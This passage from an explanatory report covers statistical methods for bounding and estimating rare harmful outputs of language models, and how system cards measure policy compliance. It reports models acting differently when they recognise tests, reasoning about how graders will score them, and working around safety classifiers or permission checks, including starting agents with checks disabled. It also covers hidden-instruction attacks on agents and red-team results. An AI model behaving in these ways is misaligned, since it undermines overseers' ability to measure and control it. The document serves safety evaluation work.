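These figures do not fit the paper's formula. After $n$ replies, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln(2\log_2(2n)/\delta)/(2n)}$, with $\delta = 0.05$. Even if every reply is valid, the margin first falls below 40 per cent at 17 replies, so an average of 9.3 replies is impossible. The margin is also narrower than the one Howard and colleagues proved, which would require 24 replies, whereas Robbins's sequence needs only 11.

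The general method is sound if the margin is valid, but a 40 per cent risk is very high. With a permitted risk of 1 per cent, Robbins's sequence needs about 980 valid replies before the user sees one.

### Sampling from an altered model

A model may give a forbidden reply to a particular prompt so rarely that ordinary sampling would take far too long to find it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse such requests. They first took one reply to each request, always picking the most probable token, and then sampled 10,000 replies to each. A model trained as a grader scored each reply from 0 to 1, and they counted replies scoring at least 0.75 as harmful. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful reply.

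| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For some requests, a harmful reply appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. Grader errors could account for part of the increase in requests with a flagged reply as more samples are drawn. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, then with 10,000 samples per request it will flag at least one reply to about 63 per cent of requests, even if every reply is harmless.

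Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with importance sampling. They take replies from an altered model that gives harmful replies more often, and then correct for the alteration. If the original model gives a reply $w$ with probability $P(w)$ and the altered model gives it with probability $Q(w)$, each harmful reply counts as $P(w)/Q(w)$ of a violation. The estimated rate after $k$ replies is

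$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(w_i)}{Q(w_i)}\, h(w_i),$$

where $h(w_i)$ is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful reply with probability 1 in 10,000, and the altered model gives it with probability 1 in 10. Among 1,000 replies from the altered model, about 100 are harmful, and each counts as a thousandth of a violation because the original model is a thousand times less likely to give it. The estimate is therefore about $0.1/1{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's probability. A thousand replies from the original model would most likely include no harmful replies.

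Angell and colleagues build the altered model by partly removing a direction in the network's internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. This makes the model refuse less often. They can also mix the altered model's token probabilities with those of the original, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. This keeps the two models similar, so that a few replies with very large weights don't dominate the estimate. The method requires access to the model's parameters.

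Angell and colleagues report that their method for estimating the rate of harmful replies needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. Its estimates from 1,000 altered replies mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones, but this comparison leaves out requests for which none of the ordinary replies was harmful. The smallest estimates, such as $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4, therefore have no independent check.

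Importance sampling estimates the rate of harmful replies to one prompt but does not give an upper or lower bound. The estimates are right on average, but a single one can be far too low. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful reply equally often, and the altered model almost never gives one of them. Nearly every test will then find only the other kind, and its estimate will be about half the true rate.

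### Searching the tree of continuations

Nazeri and colleagues compute lower bounds that hold with certainty if the labels are correct. They treat all possible replies to one prompt as a tree that starts from the empty reply and adds a token at each branch. Multiplying the token probabilities along a path gives the probability that the model's reply starts with those tokens.

The search repeatedly takes the most promising unfinished reply and extends it by each of its most probable next tokens. Whenever the grader labels an extended reply as forbidden, the search adds that reply's probability to a running total and stops extending it. For example, if an opening has probability 0.001 and the next token makes it forbidden with probability 0.2, the total grows by 0.0002. The total never exceeds the true violation rate, because every reply counted is forbidden and none is counted twice.

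This requires that no continuation can make a forbidden opening acceptable. A ban on certain words meets this requirement, but a ban on false claims may not, because the model could correct itself in the next sentence.

Nazeri and colleagues judge how promising a reply is by combining its probability with a measure of how closely the network's activations resemble those for known harmful replies. If this guidance is poor, the search finds fewer forbidden replies and the bound is weaker but still correct.

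In one experiment, Phi-4 was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and a reply counted as forbidden if it named any of three chemicals. The total budget was 1,000 tokens, enough for only about a dozen complete replies. Ordinary sampling found no violations and gave a 95 per cent interval for the violation rate of zero to 26 per cent. At the same settings, the search proved a lower bound on the rate of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$, so the two methods together leave the rate almost completely unknown.

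For a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the bounds were much higher, reaching $1.34 \times 10^{-6}$ for a question about robbing a bank. This result would show, without sampling millions of replies, that the model exceeded a policy limit of one violation in a million for each prompt.

Ordinary sampling can produce any string, but Nazeri and colleagues limited the model to its 10 or 20 most probable tokens at each step. Their results therefore show that the model can produce forbidden replies even under this restriction.

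The same tree could also give a guaranteed upper bound on the probability of an unapproved reply, equal to 1 minus the total probability of all finished, approved replies. But each long reply is so improbable that the search would have to finish an enormous number of them before the bound became useful.

### From one prompt to many

A small change in wording can greatly change the violation rate. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to write 25 versions of each of 309 requests, without trying to get around the tested models' safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated rate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ to 0.28. They then sampled 100 replies to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11 per cent of the original requests, but to 61 per cent when each request was replaced by its version with the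 highest estimated rate. A low rate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that even a close paraphrase will have a low rate.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how the worst prompts in a large sample will behave from a smaller sample. For each test prompt, they measure the probability that the model's reply shows a certain behaviour. They then estimate the threshold $q_n$ that this probability exceeds for only one prompt in $n$. A test of 1,000 prompts gives direct estimates up to about $q_{1000}$, and estimates for larger $n$ require extrapolation.

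Jones and colleagues convert each probability $q$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln q)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, implies that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line when plotted against $\ln n$. They fit a line through the ten highest scores and extend it.

For example, suppose $q_{100}$ is $10^{-8}$ and $q_{1000}$ is $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −8 to −6, and a straight line means it shrinks by a quarter with every further factor of ten. The forecast is then $10^{-4.5}$ for $q_{10{,}000}$ and about $10^{-3.4}$, or 1 in 2,400, for $q_{100{,}000}$.

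Their main experiments concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, with prompts that another model had written. For most of these tests they measured the probability of one particular harmful reply, because computing it takes only one run of the network. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new prompts.

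The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the true value 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

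In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies per prompt and checked each for a keyword indicating useful instructions. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would produce such replies more than half the time.

The total risk may be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a forbidden reply, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, using the extended line for the riskiest prompts.

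These forecasts concern a distribution of prompts. They assume that the straight line continues beyond the data, so they are not upper or lower bounds. Without that assumption, the zero-failure calculation still guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 0.3 per cent of all prompts in the distribution are worse than the worst of 1,000 random ones. But it does not limit how much worse they are, which the forecasts estimate.

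Angell and colleagues also used their risk estimates for 30 per cent of the 7,725 rewritten requests to predict the highest risk among the rest. Their predictions were accurate, but the requests were split at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups. The test therefore shows little about entirely new requests.

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. An attacker who adapts to the model would violate this assumption. They also expect their method to extend to billions of prompts, but their experiments covered increases of at most about a thousandfold. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would be a millionfold increase.

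## How evaluations of deployed models check outputs

AI companies test their models against written policies before release and publish the results in reports called system cards. The policies are in ordinary language, so a grader has to apply them to a finite sample of outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, is a recent example. Both are the same trained model, but Fable, the version for general use, has stricter safeguards.

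### From a written policy to a release

Anthropic's Usage Policy lists what people may not use its models for. To test compliance, the company gave the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, along with harmless requests on the same subjects. In one setting, the model received only the request, as it might through Anthropic's API, which developers use to build their own products. In the other, it also received a near-final version of the system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives it on claude.ai. The model wrote out its reasoning before each reply. Both settings left out the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in production, such as real-time monitoring.

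A reply to a harmful request passed if it did not help with the harm. The model's replies passed 94.67 per cent of the time (±0.73) through the API and 99.53 per cent (±0.08) on claude.ai. The model refused none of the harmless requests through the API and 0.34 per cent of them on claude.ai. Claude.ai's standing instructions were associated with a drop in failures from 5.33 to 0.47 per cent. Developers who use the API write their own instructions, so neither figure is the failure rate of their products.

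Anthropic graded strictly. In one case, the model declined to name a dose for an injection but described how to make injecting safer. Many such replies discouraged drug use, but the grader still counted them as failures because they included practical detail. A grader who approved them would report a lower violation rate for the same outputs.

The company then released the model. Its account of this test doesn't give a minimum pass rate for release, but the results did lead to changes in the model's instructions. Anthropic (2026) describes one of these changes in a set of model summaries dated 2 October. Testers had found that the model sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, so the company used the claude.ai system prompt to tell it not to describe self-harm as effective. This only partly fixed the problem.

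### Missing sample sizes

Alongside the pass rates for harmful requests, Anthropic gives margins of error but neither the number of outputs nor the confidence level. If the margins are ordinary 95 per cent intervals for independent outputs, we can work backwards. A rate $r$ with margin $m$ comes from about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, r(1-r)}{m^2}$$

outputs. That gives about 3,600 outputs for Fable 5.1 through the API, but about 53,000 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, which passed 96.34 per cent of the time (±0.16). Either one test was some fifteen times as large as the other, or Anthropic calculated the margins in some other way.

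Other results come with a sample size but no margin, or with neither.

| Model and test | Size given | Result | Margin given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, harmful requests (API) | none | 94.67% passed | ±0.73% |
| Haiku 5.5, harmful election requests | 300 requests | 100% passed | none |
| Haiku 5.5, harmful coding requests | 61 requests, 10 runs each | 84.3% refused | none |
| Fable 5.1, hidden instructions during computer use | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.07% of attacks succeeded | none |
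| Opus 5.5, requests related to disordered eating (API) | none | 95.64% passed | none |
| Opus 5.5, attempts to cross a containment boundary | none | 1.5% of cases | none |

When a developer gives the sample size, readers can calculate a margin of error themselves. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, handled all 300 harmful election requests safely, so the zero-failure bound puts its failure rate on similar requests below 1 per cent.

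The coding test is harder to interpret because its 610 runs covered only 61 different requests. The margin of error on its 84.3 per cent refusal rate would be about 3 points if the runs were independent, but about 9 points if every run of a request gave the same result. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 85.2 per cent for a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the difference of 0.9 points is too small to show which model would refuse more often on other requests.

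Comparing two models' pass rates requires a sample size. On disordered eating, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 95.64 per cent of the time through the API and Opus 5 passed 96.89 per cent. That gap of 1.25 points could easily be chance with 1,000 independent outputs from each model, but would almost certainly be real with 10,000 from each.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says, without giving numbers, that the company's flagship model is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests taken from real use and from people hired to find failures. It refers readers to the system card for details. Numbers are also of little use if nobody knows what they measure. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi points to a test on which OpenAI's score fell from 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.4-Thinking to 96.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, a rise in the failure rate from 0.2 to 3.7 per cent, and complains that OpenAI did not describe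 exactly what it was measuring.

### Conversations, languages, tools and repeated attempts

A bound on the violation rate for single replies doesn't cover conversations. In child safety tests through the API, Fable 5.1 passed 99.90 per cent of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 84 per cent (±6) of longer conversations. The requests and the grading differed, and a conversation failed if the model went wrong at any point. On claude.ai the model passed every conversation. If the margin of 6 points is a 95 per cent interval, the API test had roughly 140 conversations, and a test of that size with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2 per cent.

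For these conversations, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. To test for influence operations, such as networks of fake citizens on social media, Anthropic used 16 scenarios and generated ten conversations from each. If a model passed all 160 conversations and the results were independent, its failure rate would be below 1.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But if the scenario alone determines whether the model fails, the test has only 16 independent cases, and the bound rises to 17 per cent.

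A pass rate also may not apply to every language. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported a pass rate of 98.76 per cent (±0.29) for Claude Opus 4.1, but the tests were only in English, so the result does not measure how the model handles requests in Hindi. The Fable 5.1 tests cover seven languages, but the headline rate is an average. Sixteen policy areas in seven languages make 112 combinations. If these were equal in size, a failure rate of 0.47 per cent could mean that the model failed on more than half of the requests in one combination and on none in the others. The actual failures were also unevenly spread, since most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs.

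Pass rates were lower when the model could use tools. Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5 per cent of the 61 harmful coding requests and 87.5 per cent of 112 harmful computer tasks, such as collecting people's data without permission. Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6 per cent of the computer tasks, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks. Anthropic must therefore have run the tasks more than once or given partial credit, but it doesn't explain which in its summary.

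Results also depend on the number of attempts. Angell and colleagues found that the ranking of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, changed after about 1,000 replies per request. Some tests of AI agents now count attempts. In one type of attack, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page so that an agent reading it will act against its user. Gray Swan, a security company, built a benchmark for these attacks with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and its American counterpart. According to Anthropic, the chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 7.1 per cent for Haiku 5.5, 83.2 per cent for its predecessor Haiku 4.5, and 1.0 per cent for Opus 5.5. For Haiku 5.5, the chance ranged from 0.2 per cent in coding to 24.4 per cent when the model operated a computer through its screen.

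In a separate test with an automated attacker, fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Haiku 5.5 on computer tasks. The other test's 24.4 per cent chance of success within 15 attempts corresponds to about 1.8 per cent per attempt if every attempt is equally likely to succeed, which is at least 18 times as high. Both tests covered the same model and the same kind of task, but they used different scenarios and attacks, so each figure depends on those as well as on the model.

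The result for Fable 5.1 in the table also depends on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. Two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.07 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.009 to 0.26 per cent if the attempts were independent. The two successes came in different scenarios, so an attacker who could make 200 attempts at each scenario succeeded in two of 14, or 14 per cent. With so few scenarios, the 95 per cent interval is 2 to 43 per cent.

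### Errors by the grader

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct, but in practice another program usually assigns the labels. OpenAI's *Evaluations hub* describes an automatic grader that checks whether an output is unsafe under OpenAI's policy and whether the model complied with a harmless request. Sometimes the grader is the model under test. In ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks, each model judged whether its own attacks had used the intended flaw. A model that misunderstands a flaw while attacking it may well misunderstand it again while grading.

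Suppose a grader catches only 80 per cent of violations. If the violation rate is $p$, the grader flags at least $0.8p$ of outputs. A test without flags therefore bounds $0.8p$, and dividing by 0.8 gives the bound on $p$. After 1,000 outputs without a flag, this raises the bound from 0.3 to 0.375 per cent. The 80 per cent figure must also come from a test. If the grader caught 80 of 100 known violations, its true detection rate could be as low as 71 per cent, which would raise the bound to 0.42 per cent.

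A grader's false flags distort results more when violations are rare. If 100 of 100,000 outputs are forbidden, a grader that catches 80 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of approved outputs will flag 80 forbidden outputs and 999 approved ones. About 93 per cent of its flags are then false, and it flags 1.08 per cent of all outputs, more than ten times the true violation rate of 0.1 per cent.

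If $f$ is the share of outputs flagged, $s$ the share of violations caught and $b$ the share of approved outputs wrongly flagged, then

$$p = \frac{f-b}{s-b}.$$

With the right values, the formula gives 0.1 per cent. But if the evaluator believes that $b$ is 0.9 per cent when it is 1 per cent, the formula gives 0.23 per cent, and if the evaluator believes it is 1.1 per cent, the formula gives a negative rate. When violations are rare, correcting the total requires a very precise measurement of $b$.

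People can instead review the flagged outputs. Checking 1,079 flags at half a minute each takes nine hours and removes the false ones, if the reviewers make no mistakes. It doesn't find the 20 violations that the grader missed. Those are among almost 99,000 unflagged outputs, so a reviewer would have to read about 5,000 of these on average to find one violation.

High agreement between a grader and human reviewers is poor evidence that the grader finds violations. In this example, a grader that approved everything would agree with perfect reviewers 99.9 per cent of the time, while the grader that catches 80 violations would agree less than 99 per cent of the time. Evaluators need to measure agreement separately on forbidden and approved outputs, so they must collect enough forbidden outputs to test on.

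### Users who search for failures

A test made up of harmful requests measures how often a model fails on such requests, but the violation rate in use also depends on how common they are. If one request in 1,000 resembled those in Anthropic's test, a failure rate of 0.47 per cent would mean about 4.7 violations per million requests, or 4,700 per billion. Angell and colleagues note that people send language models billions of requests a day.

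This estimate doesn't account for people who try again and learn from each refusal. To imitate them, Anthropic gives an automated attacker up to 400 calls to the model, tells the attacker when a safeguard has blocked a request, and lets it return to an earlier point and try something else. Each task has a computer security goal that a program can check, so the result doesn't depend on a grader's reading of the text. The company ran the test eight times for each model and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as its predecessor, Fable 5.

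Outside testers also looked for failures. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. The zero-failure bound, which would put the success rate below one request in 2,000, does not apply here because the testers chose each request based on earlier replies, so the requests were not independent draws from any distribution. The result shows only what this team achieved in that time, and a more skilled team might do better.

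Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible failures. Anthropic found that in ten of them Fable 5.1 had answered only requests that the policy allows, without detecting the overall aim. In four of those ten sessions, the testers eventually obtained a working attack, and a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. On Anthropic's reading, every Fable 5.1 reply in the ten sessions was in the approved set, so a filter that judged each reply correctly would have passed them all. Amer and colleagues do not analyze combinations of permitted outputs. A policy that covers such combinations has to judge whole sequences of replies, possibly from several conversations.

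### Models that recognise a test

A sample of test outputs also misleads if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model breaks a policy in 1 per cent of its replies in use, but in a test it identifies nine out of ten prompts as artificial and never breaks the policy on those. The measured violation rate will then be about 0.1 per cent. A larger sample will make this estimate more precise but will not correct it.

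Researchers can test whether a model behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation by changing its internal activations. In an experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the activity associated with this recognition and compared the model's behaviour. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi reports that some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, while results on other evaluations changed little. The commentary concludes that the model may be somewhat more willing to take part in misuse than its test results suggest. However, suppressing internal activity can have side effects, so some of the increase may be unrelated to recognising tests.

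A simpler method is to count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. The results are hard to interpret because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Different measures can also conflict. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 mentioned evaluation more often than other recent models did, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, indicated the opposite. Anthropic believed the Petri result was wrong.

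OpenAI looks for a related behaviour, in which the model reasons about how a grader will score or reward it. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company revised the sections on this behaviour and on alignment. It now identifies which of its tests it built after training, which matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training and badly elsewhere. OpenAI also warns in the revision that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and tells readers to consider the remaining failures and the evidence that the model recognises tests.

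Developers can avoid some of these problems by checking outputs from real use. When Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 internally, monitoring found that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started other agents with such checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. The prompts were real, so the model had less reason to suspect a test. But this figure includes only the cases that monitoring caught, and Anthropic's staff may use the model very differently from the public.

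### Policies with a stated error rate

Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy about meaning or effect state which kinds of error it tolerates and who reviews the cases that go wrong, in addition to the error rate it tolerates and the use and attacker it assumes. Their theorems do not determine which errors people should accept.

Anthropic's reports supply some of these elements. They describe the adversary precisely, as an automated attacker with 400 calls, and the company's policy experts read transcripts to see what went wrong. The reports list the policy areas and languages that the test prompts cover, but not how often such requests occur in use. They also give no tolerated rate of violations for the test of harmful requests. Anthropic does set thresholds for some capabilities, but these limit what a model can do, not how often it may break a rule. On an internal engineering test,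 for example, Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 per cent, while the company would expect 85 per cent from a model able to replace its research staff.

Regulation can also leave the maximum rate of forbidden outputs unspecified. Anthropic has written a compliance framework, which it describes as its protocols for assessing and reducing systemic risks, to meet its obligations under regimes such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models. A developer could follow such protocols carefully without committing to a maximum number of forbidden outputs per million.

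Amer and colleagues also want policymakers to consider the drawbacks of a restriction. Refusal rates on harmless requests measure some of these, but the 0.34 per cent rate for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai leaves out requests that the production safeguards block. Anthropic acknowledges that its cybersecurity classifiers still block some harmless uses. The figures for harm and for needless refusal therefore both exclude part of the system that the public uses.

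A health service could apply the recommendation to an assistant that must not give dangerous medical advice. Its policy might allow at most one dangerous reply in 10,000 for questions like those patients asked last year, and require that at most one determined tester in 100 obtains such a reply within 400 messages. The policy would also name the doctors who review complaints about dangerous replies and needless refusals. To support the first limit with 95 per cent confidence, the service needs about 30,000 independent replies with none found to be dangerous, or about 37,400 if its grader misses a fifth of dangerous replies. To support the second with the same confidence, it needs about 300 independent testers, all of whom fail to obtain a dangerous reply within 400 messages.
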